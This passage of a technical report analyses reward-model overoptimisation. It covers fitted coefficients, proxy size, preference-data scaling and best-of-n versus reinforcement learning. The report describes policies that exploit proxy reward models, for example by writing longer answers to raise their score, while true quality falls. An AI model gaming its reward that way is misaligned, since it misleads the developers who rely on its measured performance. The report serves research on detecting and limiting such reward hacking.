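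Gao and colleagues connect beta with robustness. For best-of-n, beta is the gold reward lost by going one unit of distance past the peak, since gold reward at any distance is below its peak by beta × (distance − peak location)². For reinforcement learning, beta is the peak height divided by the peak location, or the average gain per unit of distance on the way up. It is also the steepness of the curve at break-even.

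A useless proxy and a perfect one are hard to tell apart by beta alone, because both can have a beta near zero. A proxy that assigns scores at random leaves the average gold reward unchanged, so its beta is zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n can't cause a systematic decline, and its beta would also be close to zero. Dividing beta by the peak height doesn't help, since for best-of-n the result is 1 divided by the square of the peak's location.

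The drop between the peak and a fixed distance has the same weakness, because a proxy that produces no gain has no gain to lose. Measuring the drop to the end of training instead of to a fixed distance adds another problem. In Raychev and colleagues' comparison, two of the six configurations with the highest ratings peaked at step 460, where their recorded ratings ended. Their drop from peak to final snapshot is zero only because nobody rated them past that step. A drop is informative when the experimenter measures it over the same interval beyond each proxy's peak, or at the same distance for every proxy, and reports the gain alongside it.

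The most useful single score is probably the average gold reward over the distances the developer expects to use. For best-of-n, it equals alpha times the average of d minus beta times the average of d² over that range. The average is higher for B over distances from 0 to 2, but higher for A from 0 to 4. If the developer expects to end up between 2.5 and 3.5, the average should cover only that interval, where it is 0.71 for A and 0.58 for B.

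This average exists even if the curve has no peak, and it doesn't require dividing by a beta that may be close to zero. If the measured points cover the range, researchers can calculate the average from them without fitting a curve. But somebody has to choose the range, and the ranking of A and B depends on that choice. Researchers should therefore fix the range before they see the curves and use the same one for every proxy.

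### How errors in alpha and beta move the peak

Small errors in the coefficients can move the peak a long way, especially for reinforcement learning, where its location depends exponentially on alpha/beta. If alpha/beta is 3, the peak is at a distance of e², or 7.39, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 55 nats. With alpha unchanged, the peak moves to 32 nats if beta is 10% higher and to 106 nats if beta is 10% lower. The peak height changes less, falling by 16% with the higher beta and rising by 26% with the lower one. For best-of-n, the same errors in beta would lower the KL divergence at the peak by 17% or raise it by 23%.

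For small errors the rules are:

- Best-of-n: the percentage change in location is the percentage change in alpha minus the percentage change in beta.
- Reinforcement learning: the change in location is that same difference multiplied by alpha/beta.

The multiplier makes late peaks particularly uncertain. With alpha/beta = 3, a 1% error in either coefficient moves the peak's location by 3% and the KL at the peak by 6%.

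The errors in alpha and beta are correlated and partly cancel. The table below accounts for this and gives approximate standard errors, as percentages of the true value, for fits of the correct formula to 20 evenly spaced points, each with an independent error of 5% of the peak height (own calculation).

| Largest distance ÷ peak location | Location, best-of-n | Height, best-of-n | Location, reinforcement learning | Height, reinforcement learning |
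|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 24% | 23% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 6% | 3% | 8% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 2.0 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

When alpha/beta is 3 and the data extend to one and a half times the peak distance, the standard error of beta is about 4%. Treating alpha as exactly known would give an uncertainty of 11% in the peak distance, but the true figure is 4%. In a bootstrap, researchers should therefore calculate the scores within each repetition and then take their spread.

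When the data stop well before the peak, as in the first row of the table, they cover only the early part of the curve, which is nearly straight, and proxies with very different peaks look alike there. For example, two hypothetical best-of-n proxies could both have an alpha of 0.80, with betas of 0.20 and 0.10. The first reaches a peak gold reward of 0.80 at a distance of 2, and the second reaches 1.60 at a distance of 4. At a distance of 0.5, their gold rewards are 0.35 and 0.375, so a measurement error of 0.02 there could hide a twofold difference in both the height and the location of the peak.

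Fitting to points past the peak as well removes most of this ambiguity. The percentages in the table also assume that the formula is right, so they leave out any error from using the wrong one. A fit to early points can support the claim that true reward rises faster under one proxy than another, but it is weak evidence about which proxy's curve will peak later.

Noise can also push the fitted beta below zero. The quadratic formula then gives a negative peak location if alpha is positive, and the logarithmic formula gives the location of a minimum. Averaging such values over bootstrap repetitions produces a meaningless number. For best-of-n, it is safer to work with 2 beta/alpha, the reciprocal of the peak location. As long as alpha is clearly positive, this quantity passes smoothly through zero when beta changes sign. Researchers can also report the share of repetitions in which the peak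 falls within the measured range. If the peak falls outside that range in most repetitions, a statement such as "later than 2.8" is more accurate than a single estimate.

### Dependence on units

Changing the unit of KL should not change which proxy looks better, but for alpha in the logarithmic formula it can. This alpha is the gold reward at a distance of 1, and the point that counts as "1" depends on the unit. KL in bits is KL in nats multiplied by 1.443, so distances grow by the square root of that, a factor of 1.201. Rewriting each formula in terms of the new distance gives these coefficients:

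| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| New alpha | alpha / 1.201 | (alpha + 0.183 beta) / 1.201 |
| New beta | beta / 1.443 | beta / 1.201 |
| New peak location | location × 1.201 | location × 1.201 |
| New peak height | unchanged | unchanged |

For best-of-n, switching from nats to bits shrinks every proxy's alpha by the same factor, so the order stays the same. For reinforcement learning, the change in alpha also depends on beta, so the order can reverse. Suppose one proxy has an alpha of 0.70 and a beta of 0.10 in nats, and another has 0.69 and 0.30. In bits, their alphas are 0.60 and 0.62, so the second proxy now has the higher alpha, although neither curve has changed.

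Dividing KL by the number of tokens has a much larger effect. The made-up logarithmic curve from earlier has an alpha of 0.700, a beta of 0.333 and a peak height of 1.00. If every response has 200 tokens, using KL per token changes alpha to −2.6 and beta to 4.7, while the peak height stays at 1.00. A negative alpha in the logarithmic formula means only that the curve passes break-even before a distance of 1, whereas in the quadratic formula it would mean that optimisation was harmful from the start.

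The same problem affects fits that use another measure of distance, such as the reward margin that Wu and colleagues used. Rescaling the margin would change alpha by an amount that depends on beta, and comparing a peak location measured in reward margin with one in nats requires measuring both quantities on the same policies.

Changing the unit of KL doesn't affect peak height, or how proxies rank by peak location or break-even distance. These three scores are therefore safer to report than the raw coefficients, as long as the researchers state the unit of KL and the scale of the gold reward. The base of the logarithm also matters, because fitting with base-10 logarithms multiplies beta by 2.30, and putting that beta into e^(alpha/beta − 1) gives the wrong peak location.

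The dependence on units also affects how to read Gao and colleagues' finding that a single alpha fits their reinforcement learning curves for proxies of every size. A shared alpha means that the fitted curves all pass through the same gold reward at a KL of 1 nat. If KL were measured in bits, the same curves would have a different alpha for each beta. The constant alpha is a convenient way to describe the data in nats, but it doesn't show that some property of the proxies stayed the same as they grew.

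## How the coefficients change with the size of the proxy

A larger reward model can learn finer distinctions between responses, so it should withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues varied only the proxy's size, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the 90,000 comparisons and the 1.2-billion-parameter policy the same. They point out that Bai and colleagues had enlarged the policy together with the reward model, so those earlier curves can't separate the effects of the two.

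For best-of-n, alpha and beta both change smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's size, so each tenfold increase in parameters changes a given coefficient by about the same amount. In reinforcement learning, one alpha fits every size and only beta varies. As the proxy grows, beta falls under both methods. Gao and colleagues plot the coefficients but give no table of values, so the examples below use made-up numbers.

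The two proxies that Gao and colleagues discarded, both smaller than 3 million parameters, also didn't fit the trends. The trends should break at small sizes, because a proxy that scores responses at random has an alpha and a beta of zero, so beta can't keep rising as proxies shrink towards the size at which they learn nothing. The trends therefore apply only to proxies that have learned something from their data.

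Gao and colleagues use the trends to predict the peak gold reward at each proxy size, but they tested their predictions by holding out large distances rather than large proxies. A direct test would fit the trends to the smaller proxies and predict the whole curve of the largest one before anyone measures it.

### What a constant alpha means

Logarithmic curves with the same alpha all meet at a KL of 1 nat. Beyond that point, the gap between two of them is the difference between their betas multiplied by d log d. This made-up example compares two proxies with an alpha of 0.60:

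| Optimisation distance | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, beta = 0.20 | Gold reward, beta = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3.0 | 9 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| 5.0 | 25 | 1.39 | 1.63 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 (peak) | 1.92 |
| 12.5 | 157 | 1.18 | 2.13 (peak) |
| 20.0 | 400 | 0.02 | 1.81 |

Lowering beta by 15% moves the peak in true reward from 55 to about 157 nats and raises it by 44%. But a developer who stops at 9 nats gets only 9% more true reward from the proxy with the lower beta. If alpha really is constant across proxy sizes, a larger proxy mostly benefits developers who optimise heavily.

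Below 1 nat, the order reverses and the proxy with the larger beta has the higher fitted true reward, by at most 0.011 in the example. The reversal is probably an artefact, because the logarithmic formula is unreliable near the origin.

Using one alpha for every size also makes the trend in beta look cleaner, because noise in each proxy's alpha no longer affects its beta. If the measurements for the first proxy are evenly spaced and reach one and a half times its peak distance, fixing alpha cuts the standard error of beta to about a sixth (own calculation).

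The drawback of sharing alpha is that any real difference in alpha appears as a difference in beta. If a proxy's true alpha were 0.65 and the shared value were 0.60, its fitted beta would be about 0.024 too low, which is most of the gap between the two proxies in the table. Gao and colleagues describe alpha as "nearly independent" of the proxy's size, so it may still change slightly with size. Part of the fall in beta could therefore come from faster early gains under larger proxies rather than greater robustness later on. Comparing the errors of shared-alpha and separate-alpha fits at held-out distances would show whether the shared value is justified.

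### Why a straight logarithmic trend cannot continue

If beta falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in the proxy's size, it reaches zero at some finite size. The trend must therefore end, but we can't infer from this at what size. Suppose that beta starts at 0.20 for a proxy with 3 million parameters. If it falls by 0.03 with every tenfold increase, it reaches zero at about 14 trillion parameters, which is 4.6 million times the original size. If the same fall takes a thousandfold increase, beta reaches zero only at about 3 × 10^26 parameters.

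When beta is zero, the fitted curve is a straight line with no peak, which implies that the developer could optimise indefinitely without harm. Any further increase in size would make beta negative, so the gold reward would rise ever more steeply with distance. If gold rewards are roughly normally distributed, the gain can be at most 1.41 standard deviations per unit of distance, and the curve would eventually exceed this limit. For the same reason, the best-of-n alpha can't exceed 1.41 when the gold reward has unit variance.

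The predicted peak becomes implausible long before beta reaches zero. The next table keeps alpha at 0.60 and compares two made-up trends that agree at the first two sizes. With each tenfold increase in proxy size, beta falls by 0.03 in one trend and by 15% in the other.

| Size relative to the smallest proxy | Beta, falling by 0.03 | Peak (nats) | Beta, falling by 15% | Peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
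| 1 | 0.20 | 55 | 0.200 | 55 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 157 | 0.170 | 157 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 714 | 0.145 | 547 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 7,400 | 0.123 | 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 440,000 | 0.104 | 13,000 |

For a response of 200 tokens, 7,400 nats is 37 nats per token. To reach that distance, the policy would have to choose tokens that the reference policy typically gives a probability below one in 10 quadrillion. No useful policy is likely to produce such text, so a peak there has no practical meaning.

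Under the second trend, beta never reaches zero, but the peak also moves outwards without limit as the proxy grows. Under a third possible trend, beta levels off above zero, so even a huge proxy would have a peak at a fixed distance. The three trends can look alike over a limited range of sizes, but they imply different things about whether a large enough proxy would end overoptimisation.

With a fixed set of comparisons, levelling off seems the most likely outcome. In the simplified model of Aouad and colleagues, the gain from 90,000 comparisons can't exceed 4.9 standard deviations, however large the proxy (calculated from their bound). On both trends in the table, the peak would exceed that limit by the time the proxy is 1,000 times its original size. The limit for real proxies could be higher, because the simplified model assumes that all knowledge of quality comes from the comparisons,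 whereas a larger language model also brings more knowledge from its earlier training.

Even a prediction one step ahead needs an accurate beta. If the trend predicts 0.14 and the true value is 0.147, the predicted peak is at 714 nats and the true peak is at 475. The estimates are also likely to be least accurate for the largest proxies, because a larger proxy peaks later and the same experiment covers less of its curve. An extrapolation to still larger proxies depends heavily on these estimates.

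### Proxies with equal validation loss

A small proxy trained on plenty of data can have the same validation loss as a large one trained on less. Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two such proxies are equally robust, which would mean that size affects robustness only by lowering the loss.

Their evidence, which they call weak, is a graph of gold reward against validation loss for proxies of many sizes trained on different amounts of data. The gold reward is the best-of-n score at n = 1,000, and most points are averages over several random seeds.

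Gold reward at a single distance doesn't measure robustness. Proxies A and B, whose curves crossed in the earlier made-up example, have gold rewards of 0.75 and 0.76 at n = 1,000. They would look almost equally good on a graph of gold reward at that distance, although only B has passed its peak.

A stronger test would pair proxies with nearly equal losses but very different sizes, then compare their fitted betas or measured declines. Gao and colleagues' experiment could support this test because they ran best-of-n for every combination of proxy size and amount of data.

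The earlier theoretical model of a proxy that becomes misleading at high scores is another reason for doubt. In that model, responses past the turning point are so rare that Gao and colleagues' validation set of 10,000 pairs would probably include none. Two proxies could then have the same loss on that set even if they behaved very differently on the responses that best-of-n selects when n is large.

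*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* provides direct evidence against the hypothesis. It compares five proxies of 44 million parameters, trained on the same data and differing only in random seed. Their validation losses differed slightly, but the differences did not predict which proxies would overoptimise. The proxy with the highest loss showed no overoptimisation under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

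Five proxies of one size are a small sample, and the hypothesis might still hold for averages over many seeds. Such averages would be enough to describe a trend, but a developer has to choose between individual reward models, and these results suggest that models with nearly equal losses can differ in robustness.

### Later studies of proxy size

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* also contains the closest repetition of the size sweep. It used openly available Pythia models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters as proxies, and a separate gold model with 7 billion parameters. Each proxy was trained on 46,000 comparisons, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. The best-of-n curves, averaged over five seeds, followed a trend similar to the one Gao and colleagues found.

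The researchers call this a qualitative reproduction, and they did not refit alpha or beta. They stopped their best-of-n experiments at n = 12,500, a distance of 2.9, because of the computation required. Overoptimisation was hard to observe in that range, so they reversed a quarter of the training labels to make it more visible. The curves therefore support the direction of Gao and colleagues' finding under noisier labels, but they don't test the logarithmic trend. Even if the researchers had refitted the coefficients, three proxy sizes would provide little evidence of whether they follow a straight line.

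In their reinforcement learning runs, the policy changed more slowly when optimised against the 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, so they doubled the training from 3,000 to 6,000 steps. After equal numbers of steps, a large proxy can look more robust simply because the policy has not moved as far. Comparing the curves at equal distances avoids this problem.

Studies of larger and newer models mostly report final performance. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) applied one training recipe with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Larger reward models led to better scores on the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, whereas answer lengths were much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model. The larger model also gave about 3% higher accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the choice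 of reward model changed results on programming benchmarks by less than 1%.

This suggests that size still helps against at least one common kind of exploitation. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found only "modest gains" in policy training from larger reward models. A constant alpha would predict modest gains for policies that stay close to the reference policy, but they would also appear if the larger reward models were hardly more robust. Final scores can't separate these explanations, because they don't show how the gold reward changes with distance.

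Two other studies come closer to a gold curve. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* plots proxy and gold rewards during training, for proxies of three sizes, to compare training methods. Under the method it proposes, both rewards kept rising at every size, so there may be no decline for beta to describe. The effect of size on beta could therefore depend on how the developer trains the policy. Raychev and colleagues relate the ratings of their best policies to the logarithm of the judge's size, without using alpha and beta.

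No published study appears to have refitted alpha and beta across a range of proxy sizes on current models. Rafailov and colleagues refitted the logarithmic formula, but the methods they tested have no separate proxy, so they could not vary its size. Aouad and colleagues have the most suitable recent measurements, with best-of-n results for three proxy sizes. They report how peak reward depends on the amount of data at each size, but not how it changes with proxy size.

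Fitting alpha and beta to their existing scores would need no new responses, but it would be a weak test of the logarithmic trend. Their largest proxy is less than seven times the size of their smallest, compared with a factor of 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sweep. If beta fell by 0.03 with each tenfold increase in proxy size, it would fall by only about 0.025 over a sevenfold range, and differences between random seeds could easily hide that.

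## How the curve changes with the amount of preference data

Developers can also try to make a proxy more robust by training it on more comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that this works, but found no clean rule for how alpha and beta change with the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues later proposed a rule for the peak height alone, saying that it grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This rule fits the best-of-n formula if alpha stays constant as the data grow, but Gao and colleagues' results make a constant alpha doubtful for small datasets.

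### Little gain below 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the number of training comparisons for a 12-million-parameter proxy under reinforcement learning and for proxies of every size under best-of-n. More data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a validation loss close to chance, and optimising for them barely raised the gold reward. Beyond that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The threshold was roughly the same for every size, although larger proxies might be expected to start learning from fewer examples. Gao and colleagues warn that this similarity across sizes contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artefact of their setup.

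A small dataset also means few training steps, so the cause could have been too little training rather than too little data. To check, Gao and colleagues compared four passes through 2,000 comparisons with one pass through 8,000, which takes the same number of steps. The accuracies in this table are this report's own calculations, which assume that proxy and gold scores are jointly normal and that the proxy is well calibrated.

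| Comparisons | Passes | Validation loss | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 | 55% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 | 55% |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 | 61% |

Guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Repeating the data reduced the loss by only 7% as much as adding new data did, and it left the gold reward unchanged. Gao and colleagues chose a range in which performance rises sharply, so the test doesn't show whether extra passes over the data would help a proxy trained on 90,000 comparisons.

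"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" plots the best-of-n alpha and beta against the amount of data, averaged over proxy sizes. It gives no values and describes the trends as less clean than those for proxy size. One likely reason is the threshold amount of data below which proxies do little better than chance. Beta starts from zero there, as it does for very small proxies, so a formula in which beta only falls can't fit the whole range. Averaging over proxy sizes also mixes proxies that learn at different speeds.

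### Why the number of comparisons limits the gain

Aouad and colleagues consider a developer who has M comparisons and keeps the policy within a KL of K nats. In their simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M. The limit from K is the square-root ceiling derived earlier, while the limit from M has a separate proof.

In the model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a new prompt with probability p. The developer chooses which pairs of responses to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompt.

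The proof starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing an unlabelled one brings an average gain of zero. The policy can therefore do no better than to choose the best suitable response among the 2M, or an unlabelled one if all of those are below average.

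Let Z be the gain from that ideal choice. Z is either zero or the gain of one of the suitable compared responses. For any positive number t, e^(tZ) is therefore at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × gain) over all of these responses. There are at most 2pM of them on average, and for a normal reward e^(t × gain) averages e^(t²σ²/2), so

average of e^(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, e^(t × average Z) is never larger than the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

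gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the same expression as in the proof of the KL ceiling, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of the KL. The best choice of t gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The next table shows how slowly this limit grows when σ and p are both 1. The third column uses a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* for the expected maximum of normal draws.

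| Comparisons (M) | Responses compared (2M) | Expected best of 2M draws | Upper limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1,200 | 3.29 | 3.77 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 3.62 | 4.07 |
| 90,000 | 180,000 | 4.52 | 4.92 |
| 300,000 | 600,000 | 4.77 | 5.16 |

Five hundred times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. Doubling the limit for 600 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can come close to this limit by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses. This gives their full ranking, so the policy can choose the best suitable one. The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so for large M and K the guaranteed gain is about 71% of the upper limit.

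They conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. But this advice is hard to apply, because p is unknown and the two limits imply different budgets. With 90,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper limit stops growing at 12.1 nats and the guaranteed gain stops growing at 6.05 nats. In best-of-n, these budgets correspond to about 490,000 and 1,150 samples per prompt. The rule is more useful for estimating how much extra data would help, since doubling M adds at most 0.69 nats to the budget.

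### The experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from their gold model. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the peak gold reward on 128 new prompts, using best-of-n up to n = 8,192 and the reweighting method described earlier.

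They then fitted a + b × f(M) to the peak rewards of ten models, using four different functions f. These are the R² values for some of the settings:

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noise-free | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
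| 4B | Noise-free | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √(log M) and log M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, neither of these two fit significantly better in any of the four settings (p ≥ 0.39 after correction for multiple tests). For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit significantly better when the labels were noise-free.

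The two functions are hard to tell apart because √(log M) grows by only 40% over the whole range, from 2.53 to 3.55. Over such a short interval, its square, log M, is almost a linear function of it. If the peak reward followed √(log M) exactly, a fit with log M would still have an R² of 0.998 (own calculation, for ten points evenly spaced in √(log M)). If the two fits agreed at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, their predicted improvements over the smallest dataset would still differ by only 10% at 30 million.

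The intercept a also makes the test more lenient. In the simplified model with p = 1, the gain should grow by about 40% over the range, but a fit with a free intercept can match any amount of growth. A high R² therefore supports the predicted shape of the curve but not the predicted 40% growth.

The experiment with noise-free labels shows no sign of a threshold at 2,000 comparisons. Three of the ten models for the smallest proxy were trained on about 2,000 comparisons or fewer. If the gain had been flat up to 2,000 comparisons and had then grown in proportion to √(log M), the straight-line fit would have had an R² of about 0.96 (own calculation), below the measured 0.992. Qwen3 is a much newer family than GPT-3, so its models may need fewer examples to learn what the gold model rewards.

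But proxies trained on more comparisons also trained for more steps and on more prompts. Each training step used 600 comparisons from two prompts, so the smallest dataset gave a proxy one step on two prompts, while the largest gave it 500 steps on 1,000 prompts. The improvement could therefore come partly from longer training or from a wider variety of prompts. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated passes separated training steps from data, but Aouad and colleagues report no such test. They also call some of the models checkpoints, which suggests that these models are snapshots of a single training run. If so, the points share any peculiarities of that run, and the fit looks more precise than it would across separate runs.

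### Noisy labels

People sometimes prefer the worse response, but Aouad and colleagues prove that the same upper limit on the gain holds for these noisy labels. To show that the limit is nearly attainable, they score each response by the share of its comparisons it wins. The labelling errors average out as the number of responses grows, so the policy eventually loses almost nothing. The proof doesn't show how soon this happens. With 300,000 comparisons and a noise scale equal to the standard deviation of the gold reward, its upper bound on the loss is about 30,000 standard deviations (own calculation), which is too large to be useful in practice.

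In the experiment, label noise made the fit to √(log M) worse, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963, compared with 0.970 to 0.992 for noise-free labels. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out. That would produce a slow start, which might also explain why log M fitted slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy.

Describing the noise requires knowing which labels were reversed, as well as how many. A third of the labels were reversed in this experiment, but mostly in pairs of similar quality. The label is wrong 45% of the time when the gold scores in a pair differ by 0.2, but only 12% of the time when they differ by 2. Reversing a third of all labels regardless of quality would do more damage, because it would mislabel the clearest pairs as often as the close ones.

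Noise may also affect the decline after the peak, which matters more for a robustness score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeated its experiments with 35% of the labels reversed instead of 25%. Combining several proxies still improved performance and reduced overoptimisation under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Neither this study nor the one by Aouad and colleagues fitted alpha and beta at different noise levels, so it is unclear which coefficient noise changes more.

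### What the square-root-log rule leaves out

The rule predicts a plateau instead of a decline. The proof of the upper limit allows for a policy that makes the best possible use of the labels, and the proxy in the matching construction is the best estimate of each reward given the labels. Optimising for such a proxy can't lower the average gold reward. Real proxies make systematic errors that optimisation exploits. The rule doesn't cover these errors, so it gives no value for beta without a further assumption.

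Aouad and colleagues also tested the rule only on selecting and reweighting existing responses, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can produce responses that the reference policy would almost never write, and the proxy's errors on those responses could make the curve peak earlier and at a lower true reward.

The proof is less closely connected to the experiment than the good fit suggests. In the experiment, each response appeared in only one comparison. If rewards were independent, the labels would show only that each winner was the better of two responses. Its expected reward would then be 0.56 standard deviations above average, and more data could not raise the gain beyond that (own calculation). The test prompts were also new, so the policy could not choose any of the compared responses. The proxies must have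 improved by learning features of good responses that carry over to new ones. The model represents this generalisation only through p.

The value of p also determines whether data or distance is the tighter limit. Best-of-n with 8,192 samples has a KL of 8.01 nats. With p = 1, log(1 + 2pM) exceeds 8.01 at about 1,500 comparisons, and more data would no longer raise the upper limit. The measured peaks kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons. The upper limit could explain this growth only if p were about 0.005 or less, and the predicted gain would then double over the range instead of rising by 40%. Actual gains can grow while staying below a fixed limit, so the results don't contradict the theorem, but they can't confirm its explanation.

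The normal distribution is another approximation. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were skewed towards low values. Distributions with this skew often have short upper tails. When they do, the best score rises more slowly as more responses are drawn than it would under a normal distribution.

M is also an incomplete measure of the data, because some comparisons are more informative than others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) trained reward models on pairs made of the best of N responses and a randomly chosen one. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The smaller dataset required twice as many generated responses, and finding the best of 16 takes a labeller more work than choosing between two. The choice of pairs also depends on the rewards, which violates the assumptions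 behind the square-root-log rule. The study measured accuracy on held-out comparisons, so it doesn't show whether the more informative pairs delay the peak.

More labels from a gold model may help more than the same number of human labels, because the proxy also learns the gold model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues warn in the 2023 version of their study that synthetic experiments give only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Learning the gold model's mistakes could also partly explain a fall in beta with more data.

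### Combining the rule with the best-of-n formula

The square-root-log rule describes only the peak height, so obtaining alpha and beta requires a second assumption. A natural but untested one is that the KL at the peak grows in proportion to log M, as the recommended budget does. The optimisation distance at the peak, √KL, then grows as √(log M), as does the height.

For best-of-n, the earlier formulas for the peak then give a constant alpha and a beta that falls as 1/√(log M). In this made-up example, alpha is 0.80 throughout and beta is 0.20 at 600 comparisons:

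| Comparisons | Beta | Peak location | KL at the peak (nats) | Peak height | Gold reward at a distance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.200 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6,000 | 0.171 | 2.33 | 5.4 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 60,000 | 0.153 | 2.62 | 6.9 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 300,000 | 0.142 | 2.81 | 7.9 | 1.12 | 0.66 |

Five hundred times as much data lowers beta by 29% and raises the peak true reward by 40%. If a developer stops optimising at a distance of 1, the extra data raises true reward by only 10%, much as in the earlier example of a larger proxy.

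For reinforcement learning, the same assumption changes the other coefficient. In the logarithmic formula, beta is the peak's height divided by its location, so it would stay constant, while alpha would rise by 0.34 times beta over the same range. Gao and colleagues found the opposite for proxy size, where alpha stayed constant and beta fell. More data and a larger proxy may improve robustness in different ways, or the peak in real training may not move as √(log M).

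The best-of-n version agrees with Gao and colleagues' general finding that more data reduces overoptimisation. But a constant alpha is plausible only well above their threshold, if at all. Under the same assumptions as the accuracies calculated earlier, their validation losses imply a correlation between proxy and gold of about 0.15 at 2,000 comparisons and 0.34 at 8,000. If alpha is 1.41 times the correlation, as in the idealised model, it would more than double, from 0.21 to 0.48. Over the same interval √(log M) grows by only 9%, far too little to explain the sharp rise in performance they describe.

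Aouad and colleagues' peak heights are also compatible with a changing alpha. If beta is close to zero, every curve is still rising at n = 8,192, and the highest measured reward is about 2.83 times alpha. That reward grows as √(log M) if alpha does. More data would then make the proxy more accurate from the start without making it more resistant to heavy optimisation.

The full curves could distinguish between these two explanations. Aouad and colleagues plot best-of-n curves for the smallest proxy at 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons. If the first explanation is right, the fitted alpha should be the same for all four curves, and so should beta multiplied by √(log M). Beta itself would fall by only 29% from the smallest dataset to the largest, so the test would also need several training runs at each size to show that the fall exceeds the variation between seeds.

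## Whether the score belongs to the proxy or to the whole set-up

Gao and colleagues treat a smaller beta as a sign that the proxy is more robust, but a gold curve also depends on the policy, the optimisation method and its settings. If a score describes the proxy, it should stay about the same when any of these changes while the proxy is held fixed.

To choose between proxies, the score only needs to rank them in the same order under each optimisation method, even if its values change. Suppose true reward peaks at distances of 2.0 for one proxy and 2.5 for another under best-of-n, and at 6 and 8 under reinforcement learning. The peak comes later for the second proxy under both methods. If the order reversed, the score would describe only a particular combination of proxy and method.

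### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

Best-of-n chooses among responses sampled from the reference policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy at each step, and the changes build up, including those that don't improve the reward. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the best-of-n experiments ended at a distance of 2.9, while the plots for reinforcement learning with the same proxies extend to 12.2, which is a KL of 150 nats. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good measure of optimisation within one method but shouldn't be used to compare methods.

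Plotting gold reward against proxy score brings the curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n closer together. But reinforcement learning still needs a larger rise in proxy score at first to reach the same gold reward, and it later peaks at a higher gold reward. The difference in peaks is more serious for a robustness score. Changing the horizontal axis can move a peak sideways but can't change its height, so even peak height depends on the method as well as the proxy.

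Gao and colleagues don't explain the higher peak. One possibility is that best-of-n chooses separately for every prompt, so it can select a single odd response that the proxy overrates. Reinforcement learning has to change the policy's weights, which favours changes that raise the score on many prompts.

The proxy may also be much worse at judging the unusual responses that reinforcement learning produces. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* calls a response unsupported if it contains a token that a language model estimates would not occur at that point in the proxy's training data. The share of unsupported responses grew during training. When the researchers paired responses with the initial model's answers, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of supported pairs but only 58.10% of unsupported ones, which is not much better than chance.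 The proxy's accuracy therefore depends on which responses the optimiser leads the policy to produce.

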